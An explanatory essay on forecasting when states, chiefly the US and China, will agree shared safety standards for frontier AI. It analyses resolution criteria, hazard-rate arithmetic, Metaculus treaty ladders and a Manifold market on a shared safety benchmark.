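# Forecasting when states will agree shared safety standards for frontier AI

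## What counts as an agreement, and what a forecast date means

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some governments test these models and some regulate them, mostly under their own rules. A shared safety standard would be one named set of tests, thresholds or required practices that two or more states adopt for frontier AI. Forecasters have tried to estimate when states, especially the United States and China, which lead the field, will agree on one. Some post probabilities on public platforms such as Metaculus or trade on prediction markets such as Manifold. Others answer expert surveys or reason from base rates, meaning how often or how fast similar things happened in the past.

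Forecasters can't answer "When will states agree?" until they specify which states, what sort of agreement and which standards they mean. They do this in the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a question ends as yes or no.

A press conference on 20 November 2026 illustrates how much depends on those rules. President Trump, back from meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, told reporters that the two leaders had agreed to do "joint guardrails" on AI. Nobody had announced what the guardrails would look like, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A forecasting question might have asked whether the US and China would agree on AI safety standards by the end of 2026. If its criteria accepted a president's public statement that he and his counterpart agreed, it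 would have resolved yes that Friday. If they required a published text that names a test, it would still have been open in December and seemed unlikely to resolve yes. Two forecasters who read the news the same way could therefore give probabilities of 95% and 2% because they were using different criteria.

### Which states, which standards, what sort of agreement

A forecast date depends partly on which states have to agree. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief about the government bodies that test frontier models, compares three possible memberships. The first is the group that signed the Seoul Declaration of 2024, ten broadly like-minded countries and the European Union. The second includes the US and China, with or without the rest of the Seoul group. The third and widest is the membership of the joint AI committee of ISO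 and IEC, the two big international standards organisations. The brief rates the Seoul group high on speed of response and low on legitimacy, the ISO/IEC committee low on speed and high on legitimacy, and the US–China format in the middle on both. If that is roughly right, the like-minded countries could have a standard years before the US and China agree on one, and a forecast about the Seoul group tells us little about when that harder agreement will happen.

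"Standards" is just as loose a term. The same brief sorts standards by purpose into five types: terminology, process and management, measurement, product testing and performance, and interfaces. The ISO/IEC committee had already published documents on AI terminology and risk management by 2024, so a question that asked only for "international AI standards" would have resolved yes by then. ISO and IEC are also private organisations in which national standards bodies vote, and their standards are mostly voluntary, becoming binding only when a government refers to them in regulation. A new ISO document on frontier models would therefore not by itself show that states had agreed to anything.

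The type of standard that fits also depends on which states are involved. The brief suggests safety thresholds for the Seoul group, and incident response and recovery plans for a group that includes both the US and China. The first US–China standard may therefore cover how to respond to an accident without limiting any model, so question writers who mean a standard with limits need to say that in the question.

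The remaining term to define is "agree". Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the forms of agreement that researchers have proposed. A treaty binds its parties under international law. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out broad duties and leaves the details to later protocols, as the UN climate convention did. Soft law covers voluntary resolutions, codes of conduct and technical standards.

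The weakest form of agreement is a spoken understanding. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI) reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also concerns the use of weapons rather than the safety of frontier models, though a generous judge might still count it.

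### A scale of events

It helps to set the candidate events in a row, from weak to strong, with an example of each.

1. Official talks. Delegations meet to discuss AI and promise little beyond meeting again. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September 2026 what the article called the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although contacts between the governments on the subject go back to 2024.
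2. Joint declaration. Governments sign one text of shared aims, as they did at Bletchley in 2023. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine states and the heads of nine companies signed the text that appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).
3. Incident channel. Two governments set up a line for contacting each other when an AI system causes serious trouble. The US and China agreed to create one in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
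4. Exchange of testing practice. Government testers compare methods or examine a model together. The British and American AI safety institutes have done this with OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Scholefield and colleagues note.
5. Shared named test or threshold. States adopt the same test, or the same line above which extra duties apply. Most proposals draw the line in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed lines at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.
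6. Signed treaty. On 16 July 2026 twenty-nine states signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls it a treaty.
7. Treaty in force with verification. Verification is the means by which one state checks that another keeps an agreement. Scholefield and colleagues propose such a treaty: above a compute threshold, developers would face audits of their models, their security and their management, and an international network of safety institutes could order a pause. The nearest existing relative is in the nuclear field, where a UN conference approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 widened its mandate.

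The events are ordered by how firmly each would bind governments, but states need not reach them in that order. The treaty of July 2026 ranks high because of its legal form. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) describes its work as helping members exchange experience and technology, align national strategies and run joint research, with no mention of a test or threshold for frontier models. The Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024, the first legally binding international treaty on AI, is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A forecaster who treats "AI treaty" as a stronger version of "shared safety test" will go wrong, because states can agree a treaty that contains no test before they agree on a test.

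The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as carrying "systemic risk", and that threshold applies in all 27 member states. The condition "two or more states adopt a shared threshold" has therefore already been met, if it is read literally. Most people who ask the question want to know about separate governments that negotiate with each other, so the criteria should either exclude the EU or count it as one party.

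By early December 2026, the US and China had held official talks and agreed to open an incident channel. Together they had announced nothing higher on the scale, and even a joint declaration on AI safety is hard to find. The September commitments came out as two separate national texts, and at Shenzhen in November the leaders set out contrasting approaches, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Other groups of states had gone further. The Paris signatories had issued a declaration, the British and American institutes had tested models together, and the July treaty had grown to 38 signatories. It is unclear whether that treaty is in force, because Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 as the date of both the agreement and the Russian decree approving it. Outside the EU's single legal order, no group of states had announced a common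 threshold for frontier models, and no states had a treaty with verification. On 1 December EU ministers were still calling for a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report.

The Paris text comes closest to the subject. Its signatories commit to "establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models, which common technical standards "would" support, so they are promising to write a standard. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

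Even the number of participants differs between sources. BetaKit listed six states and ten companies, while the text on the Dutch government's site lists nine of each. A forecasting question about "at least eight states" would therefore have resolved differently depending on which page it named as its source. The September announcements create a similar problem with dates. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next round of talks "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council as promising it "in November 2026". A meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording, which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported.

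### From a probability to a date

Once the event is defined, a forecast of its timing can take several forms, and simple arithmetic converts one into another. The simplest is a probability by a deadline, such as "20% by the end of 2030". A date ladder gives a probability for each of several deadlines, such as 2030, 2035 and 2040. A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. A yearly hazard is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before then.

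Suppose the hazard stays the same every year, and call it *h*. The chance that the event has still not happened after *t* years is

$$S(t) = \exp(-ht)$$

and the chance that it has happened is 1 − S(t). Setting S(t) to one half gives the median, ln 2 / *h*, or about 0.693 divided by the hazard. A hazard of 5% a year gives 0.693 / 0.05, which is about 14 years. (Strictly, *h* is a continuous rate, and at 0.05 the chance within any single year is 4.9%. A forecaster who means exactly 5% per calendar year gets a median of 13.5 years. Nobody forecasts diplomacy well enough for the difference to matter.)

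Counting from the end of 2026, three hazards produce these ladders. The numbers are pure arithmetic and nobody's actual forecast.

| Yearly hazard | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 16% | 24% | 2061 |
| 5% | 18% | 36% | 50% | late 2040 |
| 10% | 33% | 59% | 75% | late 2033 |

Small differences in the annual hazard move the median date by decades. A forecaster who puts the chance of agreement at 2% a year and one who puts it at 5% differ by only ten percentage points on the 2030 question, but by about twenty years on the median date. This is a reason to compare forecasters by their probabilities for near deadlines, and to treat a median date in the 2050s with some suspicion when it is given without them.

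The conversion also works in reverse. A forecast of 10% by the end of 2030 implies a hazard of about 2.6% a year, and if that rate stayed constant, the median would fall in 2053. But diplomacy clusters around summits, changes of government and accidents, so a constant hazard is at best an average over good and bad years. A ladder shows how the forecaster expects the hazard to change. Someone who says 10% by 2030 and 40% by 2035 has a hazard of about 8% a year in the later period, three times the earlier one, so it is fair to ask what they expect to change around 2030.

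### Events that may never happen

With any constant hazard above zero, S(t) approaches zero over time, so the formula implies that the event is certain to happen eventually. That is a strong assumption for a shared US–China safety standard, because the two governments may never agree, or AI may change so much that the question stops making sense.

We can allow for this by adding a probability *q* that the event ever happens. The chance that it has happened by year *t* is then *q*(1 − exp(−*ht*)), which never exceeds *q*. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the US and China ever adopt a shared test, and that if they do, the timing follows a 5% hazard. The probability that they have adopted one rises towards 40% over time but never reaches 50%, so this forecaster has no median date.

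The same forecaster does have a conditional median, which is the median date assuming the event happens at some point. Here it is late 2040, as in the table. If *q* rises to 80%, the conditional median stays at late 2040, but the forecaster now also has an unconditional median, in 2046. So "2040" might come from somebody who thinks agreement is certain, somebody who thinks it is likely, or somebody who expects it never to happen. A survey that asks only "in what year?" more or less forces the last of these people to give a conditional median. Asking for the chance that the event ever happens, and then for the date if it does, avoids this ambiguity.

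A conditional forecast gives a probability assuming that some other event happens first. An example is the chance of a shared test by 2035 given a major AI accident before 2030. Someone can consistently give a much higher probability in this forecast than in their plain forecast for 2035, because they may think the accident is unlikely.

### Spread, uncertainty and targets

Published forecasts often come from groups, and people then confuse the uncertainty within a single forecast with the spread, which is the disagreement between forecasters. A person who gives a 30% chance of agreement by 2035 is unsure what will happen. If ten people all say 30%, the spread is zero, but each of them is still quite uncertain. If five say 1% and five say 59%, the average is again 30%, but none of them believes that figure, and the interesting question is what one half knows or assumes that the other half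 does not.

Agreement among forecasters is especially easy to mistake for certainty when they are forecasting dates. A panel's members might all give medians between 2038 and 2043, which looks precise, even though each member thinks any year from 2029 to 2080 is possible. The narrow range shows only how closely the panellists agree. Recruiting more of them would give a better estimate of the typical opinion but would not reduce the uncertainty about what Washington and Beijing will do. Some of the spread in any group may also come from different readings of a vague question, and better resolution criteria can remove that part.

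A forecast differs from a target, which records when somebody wants a thing done, or has promised to do it, and carries no probability. A meeting on 3 December 2026 between US officials and companies that had signed the Trump administration's AI accord produced several targets, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date. This arrangement is between one government and its own companies, so it falls outside the scale above. Such dates are evidence for a forecaster, because people who set a public deadline usually mean to try to meet it, but a forecaster can still reasonably put 90% on one of them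 and 40% on another. The Paris signatories, by contrast, set no date for their common framework.

Campaigners' dates need more care, because campaigners use them to press for action. VOA reports that in November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and wrote that "it can't wait until 2027". That is a demand, and it would be a mistake to list it as a prediction for 2026.

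## Metaculus questions on a US–China AI treaty

Metaculus has two date ladders for an AI treaty that includes both the United States and China. One covers when the two countries will have signed such a treaty, and the other covers when they will be party to one. In late 2024, the two ladders implied median dates about eighteen years apart.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up, enter a probability and revise it later. Unlike traders on a prediction market, forecasters don't stake money or tokens. Metaculus scores them once the outcome is known, and the scores add up to a track record.

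The main figure on a question page is the community prediction, which Metaculus calculates as the median of the forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. If five people forecast 5%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 90%, the median, ignoring the weights, is 20%, while the average is 37%. Lowering the highest forecast from 90% to 61% would not change the median, so a few very high forecasts have limited influence on the result. With a small crowd, though, a few new forecasts can move the median a long way if they all fall on the same side of it.

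A date ladder on Metaculus is a question group with a separate question for each deadline. Forecasters can answer the 2030 question and skip the 2040 one, and Metaculus calculates the median forecast for each question separately. The medians therefore may not match any single forecaster's beliefs, and the group of forecasters may differ slightly between the earliest and latest deadlines.

Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators decide each outcome by the written text. Careful readers can still interpret a question differently, and this could happen with the two treaty questions because their central phrase is imprecise.

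### The two ladders

The title of Metaculus question 21219 (the signing question) asks whether, before each of several years, the US and China will have signed an AI regulation treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". Question 21225 (the party question), *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), uses the same phrase about controlling or monitoring AI development. The party question opened on 12 March 2024 and closes on 1 January 2040.

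| Question | Date of the values | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Signing | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Signing | by October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Party | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party | October 2025 | 16% | 25% | not shown |

The deadline for each rung is the start of the year named. The signing question says "before", and Metaculus resolved the 2025 rung of the party question as no on 1 January 2025. A forecast for "by the end of 2030" therefore allows a year more than the 2030 rung. At the rates that the October 2025 ladders imply, the extra year would add about three percentage points to the signing figure and two to the party figure.

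Judging by their titles, both questions are about a treaty, so a presidential statement or a pair of matching national announcements shouldn't count. That rules out the incident channel of September 2026 and the "joint guardrails" of November. A treaty with a hundred other members would count, as long as the US and China were both in it. The titles are vague about what the treaty must contain. A treaty that caps training compute "controls" AI development, and one that makes governments report large training runs to one another presumably "monitors" it. It is less clear whether a duty to report accidents would be enough.

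Neither set of questions directly forecasts a shared safety standard. A treaty on reporting training runs could resolve both as yes even if it named no safety test. Both would stay open if the two governments adopted the same test without a treaty.

Few people made these forecasts. According to Metaculus, the signing question had 19 forecasters in January 2025 and 26 by October, when the party question had 22. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* page lists both questions, along with one about when AI systems will write programs that can themselves program AI systems, which has 627 forecasters. The page shows three comments on the party question and one on the signing question, so the forecasters have left almost no reasoning for others to check.

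### From the ladders to medians and yearly hazards

A ladder that crosses 50% contains a median date, which simple interpolation can recover. In December 2024 the signing ladder stood at 35% for 2030 and 58% for 2035. If the probability rises in a straight line between the two, it reaches 50% at

$$2030 + 5 \times \frac{50-35}{58-35} \approx 2033.3$$

or around April 2033. Assuming a constant yearly hazard between the rungs gives the start of 2033, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

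The hazard itself comes from comparing the chances that the treaty has *not* happened. If the probability is P₁ at one deadline and P₂ at the next, five years later, the yearly hazard between them is

$$h = \frac{1}{5}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-P_1}{1-P_2}\right)$$

Between 2030 and 2035, the implied yearly chance is ln(0.65/0.42)/5, or about 8.7%, for the December 2024 signing question and ln(0.80/0.70)/5, or about 2.7%, for the October 2024 party question. The crowd's yearly chance was thus more than three times as high on the signing question as on the party question.

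The party ladder reaches only 37% by 2040, so estimating its median requires an assumption about later years. The hazard between 2035 and 2040 is about 2.1% a year. If it stays at that rate, the probability reaches 50% after another ln(0.63/0.50)/0.021 ≈ 11 years, which puts the median at about 2051. This date is an extrapolation rather than a Metaculus forecast, and a different assumption would give a different year.

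| Ladder | Hazard until 2030 | 2030–2035 | 2035–2040 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing, December 2024 | 9% | 8.7% | 6.7% | 2033 |
| Signing, by October 2025 | 7% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 2040 |
| Party, October 2024 | 4% | 2.7% | 2.1% | about 2051 (extrapolated) |
| Party, July 2025 | 5% | 2.9% | 3.1% | about 2046 (extrapolated) |
| Party, October 2025 | 4% | 2.3% | unknown | about 2053 (extrapolated) |

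(The hazards until 2030 are rounder than the rest because they depend on the exact day of the forecast.)

The extrapolated dates are sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. Between October 2024 and July 2025, the party ladder's 2030 figure fell by one point, its 2035 figure did not change and its 2040 figure rose by three points. That three-point rise was enough to bring the extrapolated median forward by five years. By October 2025, lower figures for 2030 and 2035 had delayed it by about seven years.

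The median depends even more on the assumption that a treaty is certain to come eventually. The party ladder of October 2024 rises ten points between 2030 and 2035, then seven between 2035 and 2040. Suppose each later five-year gain is again 70% of the one before, as expected if there is a fixed chance that the treaty never happens. The remaining gains then total about 16 points, so the probability levels off near 53% and crosses 50% only around 2062. If it levelled off four points lower, it would never reach 50%. The three published numbers are therefore compatible with a median of 2051, a median of 2062 or, allowing for a little noise, no median. It is safer to quote the party ladder as 37% by 2040 and leave the median out.

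In every row but the first, the hazard is highest in the years before 2030. Without written reasoning, it is hard to tell why. The forecasters may think that AI will soon force a decision and that governments that haven't agreed by then probably won't, or they may just have chosen neatly spaced answers.

### Why the signing ladder fell in 2025

The median on the signing question moved from 2033 to 2040 in less than a year. Part of that shift is expected, because every month without a treaty leaves less time for one. If the forecasters had kept the hazard rate implied by their January 2025 forecasts, nine uneventful months would have lowered the three figures from 35%, 59% and 71% to about 31%, 56% and 69%. They fell to 26%, 40% and 50% instead. The passage of time therefore accounts for nearly half of the drop in the 2030 figure and very little of the drop in the other two.

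Some of the forecasters may have changed their minds about Washington and Beijing, but the crowd's growth from 19 to 26 could have caused the seven-year shift by itself. With 19 forecasts, the median is the tenth from the bottom. If seven newcomers all answer low, the median of the 26 falls midway between the forecasts that used to be sixth and seventh from the bottom, even if no original forecaster revises anything. The extra weight on recent forecasts strengthens this effect. The shift is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the diplomatic outlook worsened in 2025.

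### "Signed" against "party to"

Signing a treaty and becoming party to it are legally different. A state becomes party to a treaty when it has agreed to be bound and the treaty is in force for it, which for large treaties usually requires ratification after signature. An American president can sign a treaty, but the Senate must approve it by a two-thirds vote before the US can ratify it. The US and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. If an AI treaty followed the same course, the signing question would resolve as yes and the party question would remain at no.

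Question writers can explicitly require ratification rather than just a signature. *(250M Subsidy) Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, concerns a proposed treaty to ban large training runs outside a joint laboratory. It resolves yes only if a state has completed its ratification procedure and submitted the ratification document to the treaty's depositary.

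The party figures should therefore be lower than the signing figures, and they are, but the size of the gap is harder to explain. The two governments might sign and then take some years to ratify, but the delay would have to be very long to explain the gap alone. In late 2024 the forecasters gave 35% to signature before 2030 and only 30% to membership before 2035. By interpolation, the probability of membership doesn't reach 35% until the second half of 2038, almost nine years after the probability of signature does.

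A second possibility is that many signed treaties never take effect for both countries. The party figures are 57%, 52% and 53% of the signing figures for the same deadlines, which is roughly what a forecaster would produce if they thought about half of signed treaties take effect for both countries. That view is sensible, since the US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote.

A realistic account has to combine the two explanations, but together they fit the forecasts poorly. Suppose ratification takes two years when it succeeds. Membership before 2030 then requires a signature before 2028, which has a probability of about 23% on the signing ladder. For the party figure to be 20%, nearly nine in ten signed treaties must be ratified. The same calculation gives six in ten for 2035 and slightly less for 2040. It would be odd to believe that a treaty signed in 2027 is far more likely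 to get through the Senate than one signed in 2033. The mismatch disappears if the party figure for 2030 should be 14% rather than 20%, and an error of six points is quite possible in a crowd this small.

If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the median of about twenty people would typically move by five or six points if a different twenty had answered, and the difference between two such medians would move by seven or eight. The gaps in late 2024 were 15, 28 and 33 points, and by October 2025 the first two had shrunk to 10 and 15. Chance could plausibly produce the 10-point gap. It is unlikely to produce gaps of 28 or 33 unless the two crowds differed in outlook from the start, which may well be the case because people choose which questions to answer.

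Wording could also contribute. The signing question is about an event, while the party question can be read as being about a country's status on a given date, so a country that joined a treaty and then withdrew might count for only one of them. A reader who takes "treaty" to include an executive agreement, which binds the US without a Senate vote, would see almost no difference between the questions. Both titles include the phrase about controlling or monitoring AI development, so it doesn't distinguish the questions by itself, though the two groups of forecasters may have interpreted it differently.

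The legal distinction explains the direction of the gap and could explain most of its size, but there is no evidence that the forecasters had it in mind. The gap at 2035 halved within a year although treaty law did not change, which suggests that the gap depended heavily on who was forecasting.

### Other Metaculus numbers

Three further Metaculus forecasts give a rough check, although each concerns a different event. The oldest comes from a workshop that Metaculus ran in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Around twenty professional forecasters and subject experts took part, and on average five or six answered each question. Their median forecast was a 16% chance that the US and China would, by 2030, sign a treaty requiring mutual transparency over large training runs. Such a treaty would clearly monitor AI development, so it is one of several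 kinds that would satisfy the signing question. Its probability should therefore be lower than the ladder's, and it is lower than both the 35% from 2024 and the 26% from 2025. Will Aldred, who wrote up the results, warned readers not to treat the workshop's figures as fully authoritative.

Most Metaculus forecasters on this subject answered a newer question, on whether the US and China will reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. In June 2026 the forecast was 9%, from 144 forecasters. "Agreement" is looser than "treaty", but "limit" is stricter than "controls or monitors", so the question could be easier or harder to satisfy than the ladders. Carrying the October 2025 ladders forward to June 2026 and stopping at the start of 2029 gives about 17% for signing and 10% for membership. The larger crowd's 9% is close to the membership figure, which is mild evidence that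 the signing ladder is too high, at least for the next few years.

In October 2025, the 48 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gave a 5% chance of a signature before 2031, even though this requires only one of the two countries to sign. A ban on a class of weapons is a bigger concession for a military power than a duty to report training runs, so this forecast doesn't contradict the 26% for a US–China AI treaty. But anyone who accepts both has to believe that Washington is much more willing to let others monitor its AI development than to give up autonomous weapons.

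For a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, a 10% to 20% chance before 2030 fits this evidence better than the 26% on the signing ladder. All of these forecasts were made before the US and China agreed on the incident channel in September 2026, and forecasters might give higher probabilities today.

### The TikTok pair

Metaculus also asked forecasters how likely a US–China AI treaty would be if the US banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, or forced its sale, and how likely it would be otherwise (conditional question 21885). Eleven forecasters gave the treaty a 1% chance with a ban or forced sale and a 5% chance without one.

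The numbers don't show that forcing TikTok's sale cut the chance of an AI treaty by four-fifths, mainly because a third factor can drive both events. When relations between the two governments are bad, Washington is more likely to act against a Chinese app and less likely to sign a treaty with Beijing. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) suggests pairing events that share a driver, as well as events where one causes the other.

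An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose relations are bad with probability 75% and good with probability 25%. In bad times a ban or sale has a 95% chance and a treaty 0.5%. In good times the figures are 30% and 6%. Suppose also that, once we know the state of relations, the fate of TikTok makes no difference to the treaty at all. The chance of a treaty given a ban or sale is then

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.95 \times 0.005 + 0.25 \times 0.30 \times 0.06}{0.75 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.30} \approx 1\%$$

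and the same sum for the other case gives 5%. These are exactly the figures that the eleven forecasters produced, from a model in which TikTok has no effect.

The pair's short deadline is another weakness. Its treaty question has resolved as no, and only the 2025 deadline has passed, so the pair concerned a treaty before 1 January 2025. With so little time left, almost nobody expected one, whether or not TikTok was banned, so the forecasts provide almost no evidence about how a ban would affect the chance of a treaty by 2030 or 2035. When probabilities are this low, eleven people can also move a median from 1% to 5% without having a firm view of the difference.

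The 5% forecast also can't be tested, because Metaculus scores only the branch whose condition came true. It resolved the TikTok question as yes and annulled the other branch. Forecasters who expected that outcome had little reason to think hard about the branch that wouldn't count. The pair was part of Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), which introduced one new pair a week for fourteen months, so forecasters had to divide their attention between it and about sixty others.

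A more useful conditional pair would have a plausible cause as its parent and the 2035 treaty question as its child. The 2023 workshop tried something similar for American policy. Its participants gave a 30% chance of US limits on training compute by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% if none did. They reasoned that a visible disaster could win support for measures politicians would otherwise not consider. These estimates are only the opinions of a few people, but they address a possible cause. Metaculus lets users build conditional pairs from individual dates in a question series, so they could do the same for the treaty.

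## Markets on a shared US–China safety test and on a moratorium

Unlike the Metaculus ladders, Manifold's question *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* is directly about a shared safety test. It resolves yes if Track 1 talks, meaning talks between serving officials, commit the two governments to a common technical benchmark or evaluation framework by 31 December 2027. On 9 May 2026 the market showed a 25% chance, which deserves almost no weight, and an automated forecast on the same page gave 7%, which deserves some.

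### Where the two numbers come from

People on Manifold trade with play money called mana (Ṁ). A Yes share pays Ṁ1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so buying one for Ṁ0.25 makes sense only to someone who thinks the chance is above 25%. With enough buyers and sellers, the price summarises what they believe. This question had no traders, so the 25% was just the market's opening value. A Manifold market can open at almost any probability.

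A wrong opening price can last a long time because correcting it earns so little. Traders on Manifold mostly buy from an automatic pool of shares. If the pool holds *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares, and the market opened at probability *p*, the usual pricing rule is

$$\text{price of Yes} = \frac{pn}{pn+(1-p)y}, \qquad \text{with } y^{p}n^{1-p} \text{ held constant}$$

This market had Ṁ100 of liquidity, so *y* and *n* both start at 100. Someone who believed the 7% could spend about Ṁ205 on about 236 No shares, which would lower the price from 25% to 7%. Each share would have a 93% chance of paying Ṁ1, so the expected profit is roughly Ṁ15, ignoring any fees, after a wait of up to twenty months. Manifold gives new users Ṁ1,000 to start with, so it's not surprising that nobody made this trade.

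Paper-to-Forecast, an automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions, produced both the question and the 7% forecast, and it gave reasons for the forecast. According to the question's background, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the talks move on to concrete mechanisms such as shared standards for evaluating dangerous capabilities. A question made this way is about something researchers want governments to do, which is itself a reason to lean towards No.

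The forecast's case for No is that American policy stresses dominance over China, and that shared technical standards have been much rarer than vague communiqués. Its case for Yes is that official channels exist, and that worry about catastrophic risks could lead both governments to settle on a particular evaluation framework late in the period. These considerations are sensible, but they don't explain why the probability is 7% rather than 4% or 12%. The system labels its questions "calibrated", which would mean that events it rates at 7% happen about 7% of the time. A single forecast can't show whether the system is calibrated, whatever the record of AI forecasters in general.

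The forecast was made with 632 days remaining, which dates it to 8 April 2026. A 7% probability spread evenly over that period is a yearly hazard of about 4.2%. At that rate, the probability in early December would be a little over 4% if nothing but time had changed. But the two governments have since opened a new AI dialogue, which makes a joint text of some kind more likely. How much that should raise the forecast depends on what the question requires.

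### What would count as a shared test

The governments must publish a commitment to a specific, named set of tests, evaluation protocols or standards for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A promise to develop a standard together counts only if the text already gives the standard's technical parameters, its capability thresholds or a named method. The Paris declaration's promise of a common framework would have failed this condition even if both Washington and Beijing had signed it.

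Separate national standards don't count either, even if each government formally recognises the other's, because the question requires both countries to adopt a single, identical set of protocols. If the US and China agreed to accept the results of each other's tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons, the question would still resolve as No, although many people would call that a shared standard.

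The commitment must appear in a joint document or in two near-identical texts that the governments release within 24 hours of each other. A wider agreement counts only if it identifies a bilateral US–China commitment or if the two governments endorse it separately but in coordination. The question would still resolve No if both countries simply adopted the same ISO test for frontier models, even though they would then have a shared standard in the ordinary sense.

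Finally, a cabinet-level official or a direct deputy must sign or formally endorse the text. For the US, the criteria list the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Commerce and the National Security Advisor. They omit the Treasury, which has led the talks. Aesop Academy (2026), a minor source, reported in May that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the American side, and Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he was again speaking for it before the September talks. The Chinese list omits the finance ministry, although Aesop Academy also reported that China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, took part in the preliminary discussions. This is probably because the question's background uses the 2024 Geneva meeting as its model, where the State Department and the White House represented the US.

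The omission probably matters little, because under the criteria eligible officials "include" those listed, and the Treasury Secretary is plainly a cabinet-level official. A strict judge could still reject a document that only Bessent and Liao had endorsed. On Manifold, a question's creator normally decides its outcome, and it is unclear how an automated question writer would handle such a dispute.

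The question is lenient in that the governments only have to commit to a test by the end of 2027, not run it by then.

### Why an exchange of best practice falls short

On 10 November 2026, a week before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange is step 4 on the scale of events from weak to strong, and the Manifold question requires step 5.

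| Condition | The plan as Bessent described it |
|---|---|
| Named tests or protocols | Not met: he named none |
| One identical standard | Not met: each country could keep its own tests |
| Joint or coordinated document | Not met: this was a speech by one side |
| Eligible official | Doubtful: the Treasury is not on the list |
| Before the end of 2027 | Met |

Even a successful exchange would leave the first two conditions unmet. American and Chinese testers could meet every month, compare methods and publish a joint report signed by the Secretary of State, and the question would still resolve as No. A Yes would require them to write something like "both governments will use this set of biological-weapons questions, with this pass mark". The requirement for a joint document could also prevent a Yes, since governments can reach an understanding without one, as they did in Shenzhen on military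 AI.

Some people advising on the talks want them to stop short of a common test. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue for a modest exchange of technical best practices, without negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country strengthens its own safety work and shares selected threats and detection methods. If the governments followed this advice successfully, the Manifold question would resolve as No.

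A single protocol would also have to fit two different systems of oversight. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that China's binding rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators there can inspect training data and algorithms, but no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, has proposed such a role, though US regulation doesn't require it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither government has a structure that combines technical testing capacity, national-security authority and diplomatic coordination. The officials who could write a common test therefore probably couldn't commit their government to it.

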